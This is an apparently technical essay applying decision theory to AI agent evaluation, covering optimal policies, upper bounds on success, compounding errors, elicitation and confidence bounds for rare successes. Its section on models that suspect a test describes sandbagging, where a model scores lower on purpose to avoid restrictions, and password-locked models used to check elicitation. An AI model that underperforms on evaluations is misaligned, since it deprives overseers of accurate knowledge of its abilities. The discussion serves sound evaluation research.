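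The amount of computation needed to find the best policy depends greatly on how the states are defined. In Singla's example, a person sees a series of offers one at a time and must accept or reject each immediately. Each offer is either worthless or has a known positive value. If the state records which earlier offers had value, 20 offers require about 21 million states. But a rejected offer has no effect on later ones, so the state only needs to record the current offer and its place in the sequence. This reduces the number of states to 41 without changing the best policy.

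### When the agent sees only part of the state

An agent may be unable to follow the policy π\* because it cannot base its action on something it does not see. The theorem applies again if we treat the history as the state. *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives* (Xuan and Wang, 2025) describes another choice of state, the belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the history. The theorem also holds for this choice.

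For example, suppose that a bug is in file A or file B with equal probability. The agent can submit a fix for either file, which ends the attempt, or run a test that points to the right file with probability 0.8, independently each time. Let *b* be the agent's belief that the bug is in A. If a test points to A, the belief changes to

*b*′ = 0.8*b* / (0.8*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*)),

so it rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after one such result and to about 0.94 after two. A result for each file brings it back to 0.5. The recursion over beliefs is

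*V*<sub>*h*</sub>(*b*) = max{*b*, 1 − *b*, average of *V*<sub>*h*−1</sub>(*b*′) over the test results}.

From *b* = 0.5, the optimal values for one to four steps are 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.896. The third step doesn't raise the value because a second test either agrees with the first, which leaves the agent's choice unchanged, or contradicts it, which returns *b* to 0.5. An agent that could see where the bug was would succeed with probability 1 in a single step.

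Beliefs are useful here because they summarise the history. After ten tests there are 1,024 possible sequences of results but only 11 possible beliefs, since only the difference between the two counts matters. In general, a belief can take infinitely many values. But Xuan and Wang point out that an agent with finitely many hidden states, actions and observations can reach only finitely many beliefs in a given number of steps, so the recursion remains finite.

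The calculation may still be far too large to carry out. With |*A*| actions and |*O*| possible observations, there can be (|*A*| × |*O*|)<sup>*h*</sup> histories after *h* steps. Ten actions and ten observations give 10<sup>20</sup> histories after ten steps. Xuan and Wang avoid listing them all by using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures, mostly the promising ones. Their search converges to the best policy as the number of simulations grows.

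Partial observation limits the best policy only if the hidden part of the state varies between attempts. The hidden tests in the gotree task are the same in every attempt, so a belief calculated from the starting distribution is certain about them from the first step. A memorised program therefore counts as optimal for this task.

### Where existence fails

Suppose an agent has one step and can choose any positive whole number *n*, after which it succeeds with probability 1 − 1/*n*. Choosing 10 gives 0.9, and choosing 1,000 gives 0.999. A larger *n* is always better, so there is no best policy. The optimal value is still 1, because it is defined as the least upper bound of the success probabilities of all policies, but no policy attains it.

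The lack of a best policy makes little practical difference to the value of a task. To get within ε of the optimal value, the agent can choose any *n* above 1/ε. Over *T* steps, it can choose an action whose value is within ε/*T* of the optimal value at each step, and the losses add up to at most ε. Bertsekas and Shreve use this argument for two steps in *Mathematical Issues in Dynamic Programming*, allowing a loss of ε/2 at each.

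With infinitely many actions, a best policy can exist but doesn't always. Suppose the agent picks a number *x* above 0 and up to 1, and succeeds with probability 1 − *x*. Smaller numbers are better, but there is no smallest one, so there is no best action. If the agent may also pick 0, and this succeeds with probability 1, then 0 is the best action. If picking 0 always fails, there is again no best action, because the success probability jumps at 0. To rule out both problems in general, Chatterjee and colleagues require the set of actions in each state to be compact, which for numbers on a line means that it is bounded and includes its endpoints. They also require the transition probabilities to vary continuously with the state and the action, and assume that every attempt ends at some point. A best policy then exists, and it is deterministic.

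If the next state can be any real number, the average in the recursion becomes an integral, which is defined only for measurable functions (roughly, those that are not too irregular). Taking the best action in each state can turn a measurable function into one that is not measurable in the usual (Borel) sense. The policy must also be measurable, or its success probability is undefined. Bertsekas and Shreve solve this by allowing a broader class of policies, the universally measurable ones. This class contains a policy within ε of the optimum if the success probabilities and transitions meet fairly weak conditions. It also contains an exactly optimal policy if, at every step, every state has an action that attains the optimum.

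These measure-theoretic difficulties do not arise for an agent that works only with text. Shreve and Bertsekas (1978), in *Alternative Theoretical Frameworks for Finite Horizon Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimal Control*, note that they all disappear when the underlying probability spaces are countable. The agent's history consists of finite strings of characters, of which there are countably many, so with the history as the state, the integrals become sums. This holds even though the world behind the text may well be continuous, since a network delay can take any length.

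### No single best policy for all long horizons

A policy that is best for one horizon may not be best for the next. In the rash-or-careful example, always choosing careful is optimal exactly when the horizon is even. To be optimal for an odd horizon, the agent has to choose rash if it is at the start with one step left, but that choice lowers its success probability for every longer horizon.

The disagreements can persist even when the horizon is long. In an example from Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues, one plan succeeds with probability 0.11 at every step. Another succeeds with probability 0.5 at the first step and 0.1 at every later one. The second plan has the higher success probability for horizons up to 52 steps, and the first does from 53 steps onwards. By then both probabilities exceed 0.997, so choosing the wrong plan lowers the success probability very little. The second plan also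 reaches the goal sooner on average, in 6 steps compared with about 9.

In another of their examples, no policy is best for long horizons. An ordinary move succeeds with probability 1/2, and the agent can repeat it. Once per attempt, the agent can instead make a bold move, which succeeds with probability 3/4. If the bold move fails, the next step is wasted, and only ordinary moves remain after that. Over two steps, a bold move followed by a wasted step succeeds with probability 3/4, the same as two ordinary moves. The bold move therefore helps only on the last step.

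An agent that does not know which step will be the last can choose at random when to make the bold move, spreading the probability over many steps. It can always improve such a policy by moving a little probability from an early step to all the later ones, which raises its success probability for every later horizon. It can repeat this improvement without end.

The example depends on an exact tie between two ordinary moves and a bold one. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues show that such cases are exceptional among policies that ignore how many steps have passed. If the transition probabilities are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, one deterministic policy of this kind beats all the others once the horizon is long enough. An evaluator can avoid the issue by fixing the horizon and telling the agent what it is.

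### What the theorem says about a language model

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model's answering of a question as a decision process in which each token is an action and the text so far is the state. The number of possible actions is finite whether an action is a token or a whole command of limited length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and at most 1,000 tokens per command, there are about 10<sup>5000</sup> possible commands.

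If the environment's replies have a maximum length as well, there are finitely many histories within *T* steps and finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these policies must have the highest success probability. Randomising cannot improve on it, because a randomised policy is equivalent to choosing a deterministic policy at random. The existence of a best policy for a language agent is therefore almost automatic. The theorem also shows that a single policy, using only the current state and the number of steps left, is best from every state.

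Calculating the best policy's success probability does not involve any model's weights, so the result reveals little about a particular model. A proof that some policy succeeds with probability 0.99 does not show that a given model can follow such a policy, or that training will produce one.

With a fixed prompt and scaffold, models with a trillion 16-bit weights can represent only a tiny fraction of the possible policies. The weights can take about 2<sup>16,000,000,000,000</sup> different settings, but a deterministic policy chooses one of 10<sup>5000</sup> commands for each of at least 10<sup>5000</sup> histories, so there are vastly more policies than settings. The best policy for a given task may still be one that such a model can represent, because it may well be simple, as it is in the rash-or-careful example.

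A model that can come arbitrarily close to the best policy may still never match it exactly. Language models compute token probabilities with the softmax, a formula that gives every token a probability above zero. An agent that should always run the tests before submitting will therefore run them with a probability slightly below 1. Its success probability approaches the optimal value without reaching it, as in the whole-number example. Choosing the most likely token every time removes the randomness, and Ayoub and colleagues evaluate their models this way after training them with softmax probabilities.

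Training may also fail to find a policy that the model could represent, which may be what happened on Dash's grid. One possible cause is that training rewards something slightly different from success. To get shorter answers, Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a discount factor just below 1 for every token of reasoning. Suppose a quick answer is right with probability 0.3, and a careful one is right with probability 0.9 but takes 1,000 more tokens. With a factor of 0.998 per token, discounting for the extra tokens reduces the careful answer's expected reward to about 0.12, compared with 0.3 for the quick one, so training would favour the policy that succeeds less often.

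A discount factor closer to 1 avoids this. Ayoub and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, there is a threshold below 1 for the discount factor. Above that threshold, any policy that maximises the discounted reward within the set also has the highest success probability and, among policies tied on that probability, the shortest successful answers. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a policy. In their experiments on mathematics problems, discounting shortened answers substantially without changing accuracy.

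### How hard the best policy is to compute

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finding a best policy is P-complete if the agent sees the full state. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows only as a power of the input size, and a P-complete problem is as hard as any in that class. Splitting the work among many processors is therefore unlikely to speed it up dramatically. If every action has only one possible outcome, however, parallel computers can solve the problem very fast.

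Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that with partial observation the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input size. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no efficient algorithm. The bug example was easy because the agent's beliefs reduced to a single number, but the theorem implies that no such simplification is likely to work for every task.

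A realistic computer task would not be easy even with full observation. The running time is a power of the size of the input, and the input is a table of all the states and their transition probabilities. A single kilobyte of memory can be in 2<sup>8192</sup> different states, so nobody could write down the table for a container with files and running programs. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz report that their verified software can handle planning problems with millions of transitions, which is far fewer than the number of states of that one kilobyte.

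People describe such systems briefly instead, for example by giving the program that runs them. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2000) proves that when the input is a very short description of this kind, the best policy can't be computed in time polynomial in the description's length. This result is stronger than the one for PSPACE because it doesn't rest on an unproved assumption about which problems are hard.

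*The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that under partial observation, it is still very hard to find the best small policy, meaning the best one with a short description. A language model's policy has a short description compared with a table of all histories. Even calculating the exact expected reward of one given small policy is complete for PP, a class that lies between NP (the problems whose solutions are easy to check) and PSPACE. Finding the best small policy is complete for NP<sup>PP</sup>, which roughly means searching for a solution when checking each candidate is itself a PP problem.

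Instead of calculating a given agent's success probability, an evaluator can estimate it by running the agent. This method does not work for the optimal success probability, because running one agent gives no direct information about the policies it does not follow.

All these results concern the worst case, and a particular task may be much easier. For gotree, the optimal value is obvious, and the hard part is writing a program that attains it.

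### The best policy within a restricted class

A model can follow only some policies, so the natural goal is to find the best one among those. Ayoub and colleagues define an optimal policy relative to both the decision process and the set of policies allowed. If that set is finite, it contains a best policy for any given task, but the other parts of the theorem can fail.

Suppose a set contains only two policies, one that always solves task A and never solves task B, and one that does the reverse. The best success probability within the set is 1 on each task, but neither policy achieves it on both. If an attempt is equally likely to start with either task, each policy succeeds half the time. A policy that read the task and then acted like whichever of the two solves it would always succeed, but it is not in the set. The theorem's proof fails here because it builds π\* by combining the best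 action for each state, and a restricted set may not contain that combination. Which policy in the set is best overall therefore depends on the task distribution.

A restriction can also make randomness useful. Suppose an agent has to go left in one room and then right in the next, that any wrong turn ends the attempt, and that the rooms look the same. An agent with no memory must go left with the same probability *q* in both rooms, so it succeeds with probability *q*(1 − *q*). This is zero if the agent always goes left or always goes right, and reaches its maximum of 1/4 at *q* = 1/2. An agent that remembered the first room could succeed every time. Language agents face a mild version of this problem when a scaffold summarises the record and leaves out a detail needed to distinguish two situations.

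The two-task example matters for elicitation because each prompt turns a model into a different policy. Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on every task and reports the average of the best result on each. Even with enough runs to rule out luck, this average may be higher than any one of the prompts could achieve across all the tasks. It overestimates how well a product with a fixed prompt will perform, but it may be more relevant for judging misuse, since someone attempting one harmful task needs only a prompt that works for that task.

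## What a tested agent's score says about the best achievable score

For a fixed task, set of tools and budget, the three meanings of capability always come in the same order:

*J*(tested agent) ≤ *J*(best elicited agent) ≤ *V*.

Testing an agent gives a lower bound on both the best success probability that elicitation could achieve and the optimal value. This is because the tested agent is one of the agents that elicitation could produce, and each of those agents follows one of the policies over which the optimal value is defined. If the tested agent succeeds in 60% of a large number of runs, both quantities are at least about 0.6.

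### Why a low score excludes nothing

In the rash-or-careful task, choosing rash succeeds with probability 0.3, and the step after choosing careful succeeds with probability 0.9. An agent that always chooses rash succeeds in about 30% of attempts, however many steps it is allowed.

If the middle state, which only careful can reach, never led to the goal, the agent's results would stay the same, because it never visits that state. But the optimal value with two steps would fall from 0.9 to 0.3. An evaluator can't tell these two tasks apart by running this agent, however many times they run it. They have to either run agents that behave differently or use knowledge of the environment to work out what untried actions could achieve.

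### Upper bounds from the Bellman recursion

Suppose that a function *U* gives a number for every state and every number of steps left. It is never negative, it equals 1 at the goal, and in every other state it satisfies

*U*<sub>*h*</sub>(*s*) ≥ max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *U*<sub>*h*−1</sub>(*s*′).

This is the Bellman recursion with "at least" in place of "equals". Brown and Smith (2022), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, call such a function a supersolution. By induction, it is never below the optimal value. The claim is clear with no steps left, and if *U* is at least *V* with *h* − 1 steps left, then the right-hand side is at least *V*<sub>*h*</sub>(*s*), so *U*<sub>*h*</sub>(*s*) is too.

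For example, suppose an agent has ten guesses at a random six-digit code. With *m* codes still possible and *h* guesses left, let *U* = *h*/*m*. A new guess is right with probability 1/*m*, and otherwise leaves *h* − 1 guesses and *m* − 1 codes. The average after the guess is

1/*m* + (1 − 1/*m*) × (*h* − 1)/(*m* − 1) = *h*/*m*,

so *U* satisfies the condition. At the start it equals 10/1,000,000, and no model can succeed with a probability above 0.00001, however capable it is. The bound depends on the description of the task being right. If a log file that the agent can read contains the code, the optimal value is close to 1.

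A badly chosen supersolution gives no information. In the rash-or-careful task, a function that ignores the number of steps left must satisfy *U*(start) ≥ *U*(middle) ≥ 0.9 + 0.1 × *U*(start). This forces *U*(start) to be at least 1, which is useless as an upper bound because no probability exceeds 1.

### Upper bounds from extra information

Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs*, obtain upper bounds on the optimal value by giving the agent information it could not really have when it acts, such as hidden facts or the outcomes of future chance events. The agent can always ignore this information, so the optimal value of the easier problem is at least as high as that of the original.

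If the agent knows every chance outcome in advance, it only needs a sequence of actions that works for those outcomes. The evaluator draws the outcomes at random many times and checks each time whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal. The evaluator then uses the fraction of draws in which some sequence works as an estimate of the upper bound on the best achievable score.

In the rash-or-careful task with two steps, the agent learns in advance whether the rash action and the step from the middle state would each succeed. If the two outcomes are independent, both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. In all other cases the agent picks an action it knows will work, so it succeeds with probability 0.93, which is higher than the true optimal value of 0.90.

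The bound also depends on how the evaluator models chance. No two-step attempt uses both outcomes, so a single random number between 0 and 1 can decide them both. Rash succeeds if the number is below 0.3, and the step from the middle succeeds if it is below 0.9. Every policy without foresight does as well as before. But careful now works whenever rash would, so foresight doesn't help and the bound drops to 0.90. Brown and Smith note that different formulations of the same problem can give different bounds.

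Brown and colleagues also penalize the agent for foresight. After each action, they subtract a penalty equal to the value of what happened minus the average value of what could have happened. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) interprets this penalty as the value of knowing the next chance outcome. The penalty averages zero for an agent without foresight, so the result is still an upper bound.

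Rash has an average value of 0.3. If it succeeds, the penalty is 0.7 and the agent scores 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If it fails, the penalty is −0.3 and the agent scores 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3. By the same arithmetic, careful scores 0.9 whether it succeeds or fails. An agent with foresight can therefore score at most 0.9, which is the true optimal value.

Exact penalties require the optimal values, which would make a bound unnecessary, so analysts use approximate values instead. Brown and Smith show that if these come from a supersolution, the new bound is at least as good as the supersolution's own. They find that without a penalty, bounds from perfect information are "often quite weak". Balseiro and Brown (2019), in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, explain that this is because perfect information is very valuable in many problems.

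The method works well in some business problems. Brown and colleagues found tight bounds for managing inventory under changing demand and for valuing financial options. In the inventory problem, the agent with foresight ordered less before demand fell. From this, they saw that their ordinary policy was ordering too much, and they improved it.

### Why these bounds say little about a particular model

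To construct a supersolution, an evaluator needs an upper limit on what every action can achieve in every state the agent might reach, including actions nobody has tried. The foresight method requires a simulator in which the evaluator can fix the hidden facts and chance outcomes, and a way to find the best sequence of actions for each draw. A warehouse manager may have both, but in a hacking task the best sequence of actions is an exploit, and an evaluator who could always find it would have little need to test the agent.

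Even the exact optimal value would often be uninformative, because it is 1 for gotree and for other tasks that a memorised answer solves. Foresight bounds on software tasks will usually also be 1, because some sequence of keystrokes solves any solvable task.

An upper bound on the optimal value can rule out success by a particular model if luck or missing information limits every agent, as with the six-digit code. If the hard part is working out the answer, the bound doesn't help predict whether a particular model will succeed, because it is the same for weak and strong models.

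### How each action contributes to the shortfall

Decision theory can also break down the gap between an agent and the optimum into the costs of its separate actions. Let *Q*<sub>*h*</sub>(*s*, *a*) be the probability of success if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* with *h* steps left and acts optimally from then on. The loss from that action is

*L*<sub>*h*</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *V*<sub>*h*</sub>(*s*) − *Q*<sub>*h*</sub>(*s*, *a*).

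It is zero for a best action and positive for any other. The performance difference identity states that

*V* − *J*(π) = the expected sum of the losses from all actions in an attempt by π.

We can prove this by following the optimal value through one attempt. It begins at *V* and ends at 1 if the agent succeeds or 0 if it fails. On average over what may happen next, each action lowers it by the action's loss. The average final value is *J*(π), so *J*(π) equals *V* minus the expected total loss.

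*Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) uses the identity in this form. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) credit the identity to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). They also give a version that compares a policy with any expert, optimal or not.

Two cases from the rash-or-careful task confirm the identity:

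- With four steps, the optimal value is 0.99. An agent that always acts rashly loses 0.99 − 0.30 = 0.69 on its first action, and then the attempt is over. Its success probability is 0.99 − 0.69 = 0.30.
- With three steps, the optimal value is 0.93. An agent that always acts carefully loses nothing at first. With probability 0.1 it is back at the start with one step left, where careful cannot succeed and rash would succeed with probability 0.3. Its expected loss is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and its success probability is 0.93 − 0.03 = 0.90.

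The size of a mistake is how much it lowers the probability of success within the step limit, assuming the agent plays perfectly afterwards. A typing error barely lowers this probability if a test will reveal it and there is time to fix it. Deleting the only copy of the data may reduce it to zero.

The identity also weights each loss by how often the tested agent reaches the situation where it occurs. This matters for agents that learn by copying an expert, since the expert's record may contain few of the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. A common remedy is to let the learner act and ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches. Viano and colleagues cite recent theory in which the advantage of asking the expert disappears if the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately.

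### Whether small errors must compound

If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently, and a single error ruins the attempt, it completes 100 steps with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, the probability falls below one half at 69 steps. The identity gives the same answer. A perfect agent would always succeed from an error-free state, so each error costs 1, and the expected total loss is

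0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99<sup>99</sup>) = 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63.

Now suppose that the agent notices every error and can repeat the step. It succeeds if it gets 100 steps right before the budget runs out:

| Steps allowed | Success probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 101 | 0.73 |
| 102 | 0.92 |
| 105 | 0.999 |

The agent still makes an error on 1% of its steps, but five spare steps make it almost perfectly reliable. So small errors compound when they are fatal, but not necessarily when the agent can repair them.

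Real agents notice some of their errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models this with three probabilities. At each step, a clean attempt picks up an error with probability *q*, and an attempt with an error either becomes clean again with probability *r* or fails for good with probability *b*. With *q* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.05, the probability of surviving 100 steps is about 0.11 if the agent never recovers (*r* = 0) and 0.77 if *r* = 0.5. In the long run, the survival probability decays exponentially in both cases, halving every 23 steps without recovery and about every 270 steps with it.

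Errors can also make further errors more likely, so that an agent does worse than the simple formula predicts. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns.

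To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When they put more wrong answers into it, the models made more mistakes at turn 100. Larger models did better with a long, error-free record, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

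Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If any error caused failure and errors were independent, GPT-5's result would require an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. Sinha and colleagues stress that small gains matter a great deal in this range. Raising the accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the task length that a model completes half the time from 69 steps to 693.

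Agents can recover from errors by running their code, but adding up numbers offers few such chances. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Agents therefore sometimes completed tasks despite unrepaired errors. The comparison does not show how much recovery helps, because errors are probably harder to repair on harder tasks, which agents also fail more often for other reasons.

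Some agents recover from their errors more often than others. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-8B, later corrected only about 19% of its erroneous steps on two sets of tool-use tasks, according to a stronger model that judged the runs. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on examples of recovery.

In some newer results, agents complete long chains of steps, while in others their performance declines steeply. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a language model compute an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through a long series of tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The paper presents its record of 196 steps as evidence that compounding errors do not set a hard limit. At 99% accuracy per step and with no recovery from errors, a run that long would succeed only 14% of the time. However, the setup repeated each basic calculation and compared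 the answers to make the arithmetic reliable, which is a form of recovery.

*ExeWorldBench* (2026) asks models to write code for 3D worlds in which each stage must trigger the next. Scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra fell as the number of stages grew. On one group of tasks, Fable 5.1 dropped sharply at around 5 stages in the standard setup but declined more gradually in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. GPT-6 Astra held up best in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex CLI. The rate of decline therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

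Liao (2026) claims in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* that a model's ability to tell right from wrong conclusions decays exponentially as its reasoning gets longer. The proof assumes that the model follows a single path without backtracking, and that nothing outside it can fully correct its accumulated errors. It also assumes, rather than derives, that each step shrinks the difference between correct and incorrect reasoning by at least a fixed factor. An agent that runs its code and reads the error message gets the kind of correction that the theorem excludes.

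### What near-optimal scores on many goals imply

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that comes close enough to the optimum on many goals must encode a model of its environment. Here, encoding a model means that someone can estimate the environment's transition probabilities by observing how the agent responds to different goals, without access to its internals.

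In the proof, the evaluator offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose an action has the intended effect with an unknown probability *p*. The evaluator asks the agent to take the action 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, that the effect occurs at most *k* times or that it occurs more than *k* times. The agent commits to one goal with its first move. If *p* = 0.3, a competent agent chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is far below 30 and "at most *k*" when *k* is far above 30. The evaluator can therefore infer *p* from the value of *k* at which the agent switches.

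Let *n* be the number of subgoals that the agent has to achieve in order, and suppose that on every goal its success probability is at least (1 − δ) times the optimal value. The error in the estimate of *p* is then at most

√[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For *p* = 0.3, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07. It shrinks as *n* grows, so even an agent with a high failure rate must encode an accurate model if it can pursue goals with enough subgoals. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent whose goals concern only the next state needs no such model, so good results on one-step tasks don't imply that an agent has one.

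The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and acts deterministically, that the environment has finitely many states, and that every state is reachable from every other. The last condition rules out fatal errors. The rash-or-careful task does not meet it, because a failure ends the attempt.

To establish the theorem's premise, an evaluation would have to compare the agent's success rate with the optimal value on each goal in the family, because even a high success rate doesn't by itself show that the agent is close to optimal. If *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 30, the optimal value is only about 0.55, so an agent that succeeds half the time is doing nearly as well as possible. If *k* = 60, the optimal value is almost 1, so the same success rate is poor. The agent must come close to the optimum on every goal that the proof uses, so a good average is not enough.

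In practice, the conclusion may hold even when the premise fails. Richens and colleagues trained agents in small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the premise. They still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the goals got longer, at about the rate in the theorem. It is unknown whether this holds in environments as large as a computer or a company.

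*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that may randomize their actions and see only part of the state. The extension requires δ to be below 1/2, because an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would reach at least half the optimal value, and its choices would reveal nothing. The goals refer to the true state, so the agent may achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent might need no knowledge of the hidden environment.

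Both theorems allow the agent unlimited time to reach a subgoal. With partial observation, the best policy in Cifuentes's proof makes its first move and then wanders at random until the right situation comes up. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking longer might make the result false. An evaluation with a fixed number of steps similarly rewards speed, so the theorem doesn't cover its scores.

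In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for agents that carry out language instructions, such as "pick up a block". These agents must have a model of the parts of the world that the instructions involve, but they don't need to model everything else.

A low score, however, does not show that an agent lacks knowledge of its environment. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may know its environment well and still fail because it plans badly. A better prompt or more training might then help it use what it knows.

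### Elicitation

Evaluators who want to bring a tested agent closer to the best score its model can achieve usually start by running it on practice tasks, reading the failed attempts and sorting the failures by how easy they are to fix.

Some failures are almost no evidence about an agent's ability. The scaffold may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse the task, wrongly believe it has no internet access, or submit its work unchecked with most of the budget left. A line in the prompt or a little training often fixes such a problem on nearly every task. If such a problem appears in the final test, the evaluator can fix it and rerun the task.

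Other failures, such as misunderstanding a technical concept, have no obvious remedy. The evaluator tries to reduce these on the practice tasks and counts any that remain in the final test as failures. A remedy can also involve a trade-off. For example, if an agent runs out of tokens because it checks every step, telling it to check less could hurt it on other tasks.

Evaluators can use the performance difference identity to look for possible improvements. They can save the state of the environment partway through a failed attempt, change one action, and let the agent continue many times from there. If the agent succeeds much more often than it does after the original action, the original action was a mistake. Because the same agent continues the attempt, rather than an optimal one, this method finds mistakes that this agent cannot recover from, including some that a better agent could.

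Improvements from elicitation can be very large. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-V3 could complete only a few additions in one turn without written reasoning, while R1, a version trained to reason, completed over 100. *LEAD* (2026) improved accuracy on long sequences of simple steps by having the model work on each step in isolation, which helped more than just shortening the record it had to read. Testing only the weaker setups would have greatly underestimated what these models could do.

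Each success after elicitation raises the lower bound on the best achievable score, but no amount of elicitation can establish an upper bound. If several skilled teams try for months and the score stops rising, that is good evidence that their methods won't raise it much further, but weaker evidence about methods nobody has tried. Setting a capability threshold includes deciding how large a safety margin to add for these untried methods.

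### When a model suspects a test

A policy can depend on anything in the history, including signs that the attempt is a test, such as artificial-looking file names, a company that doesn't exist, or instructions that resemble a known benchmark. A model that detects these signs might score lower than it could, either because training produced this habit or because it predicts that a high score would lead to restrictions.

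Suppose a model succeeds with probability 0.8 if it believes the task is real and 0.1 if it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in 90% of evaluation runs. Its measured success probability is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. More runs would only estimate 0.17 more precisely, because they would contain the same signs that the task is a test.

The 0.17 is still a valid lower bound on what the model can do, but we can't infer low capability from a low score. A high score remains good evidence of capability even if the model knew it was being tested, provided it did not cheat.

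To check whether a model performs differently when it suspects a test, evaluators can make the same task more or less realistic and compare the success rates. They can also compare runs where the model's written reasoning mentions a test with runs where it doesn't. This second comparison is less reliable, since a model may suspect a test without writing it down, and the tasks that look most artificial may also be easier or harder than the rest.

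Training the model to succeed on similar tasks is a more direct approach, because it rewards the model for using whatever ability it has. Evaluators can check whether their training is strong enough by trying it on a "password-locked" model, which a developer has trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a certain password. They then compare the trained model's score without the password to the original score with it, which shows what the model can do. Success is encouraging, but a model that hides its ability for reasons of its own may respond differently to the same training.

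## Estimating success on tasks an agent almost never completes

Even after careful elicitation, an agent may fail a task in every run. In the *FrontierCS 2* (2026) benchmark, agents must supply a research contribution that has been deleted from a project's code. Twelve agents tried each of the 48 tasks once, and on 16 tasks all twelve failed. An agent that fails every test run may have a success probability of zero, one in a million or one in ten, and the difference matters when the task is dangerous.

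### What complete runs can show

Suppose an agent succeeds in *k* of *N* complete runs. The success rate *k*/*N* is an unbiased estimate of the success probability *p*, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the evaluation equals *p*. The standard deviation of the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). With *p* = 0.01 and 100 runs, the standard deviation is about 0.01, as large as *p*. In addition, 37% of such evaluations would have no successes.

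With few runs, confidence intervals are wide even for common outcomes. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) reports 18 runs of GPT-4o on a task that required implementing four attack algorithms from pseudocode. GPT-4o failed in 7 runs (39%), and the 95% confidence interval for its failure probability is 20% to 61%.

If every run fails, the success rate is 0, but the evaluator can still calculate an upper bound. An agent with success probability *p* fails *N* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The bound is the value of *p* at which this chance equals a small number α:

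*p*<sub>max</sub> = 1 − α<sup>1/*N*</sup>.

If an agent fails all ten attempts, the evaluator can conclude only that its success probability is at most 1 − 0.025<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 0.31, with one-sided 97.5% confidence.

| Straight failures | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Upper bound at 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 26% | 31% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
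| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.12% |

If an agent fails all *N* runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success probability is roughly 3/*N*, and it takes 299 straight failures to support a claim of "at most 1%". Claude Opus 4.7's attempt at gotree cost $251, so 299 runs at that price would cost about $75,000. Establishing a bound of one in 10,000 would cost about $7.5 million.

On FrontierCS 2, a single failure by one agent is consistent with almost any success probability. If twelve agents each fail a task once, their average success probability on it is at most 22%, with 95% confidence. This bound is too low for the 16 tasks that every agent failed, because a reader picks them out after seeing the results, and some tasks will be in that group by bad luck.

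### The milestone method

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind looked for ways to learn more from a few runs. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) describe and test two of the DeepMind team's methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*.

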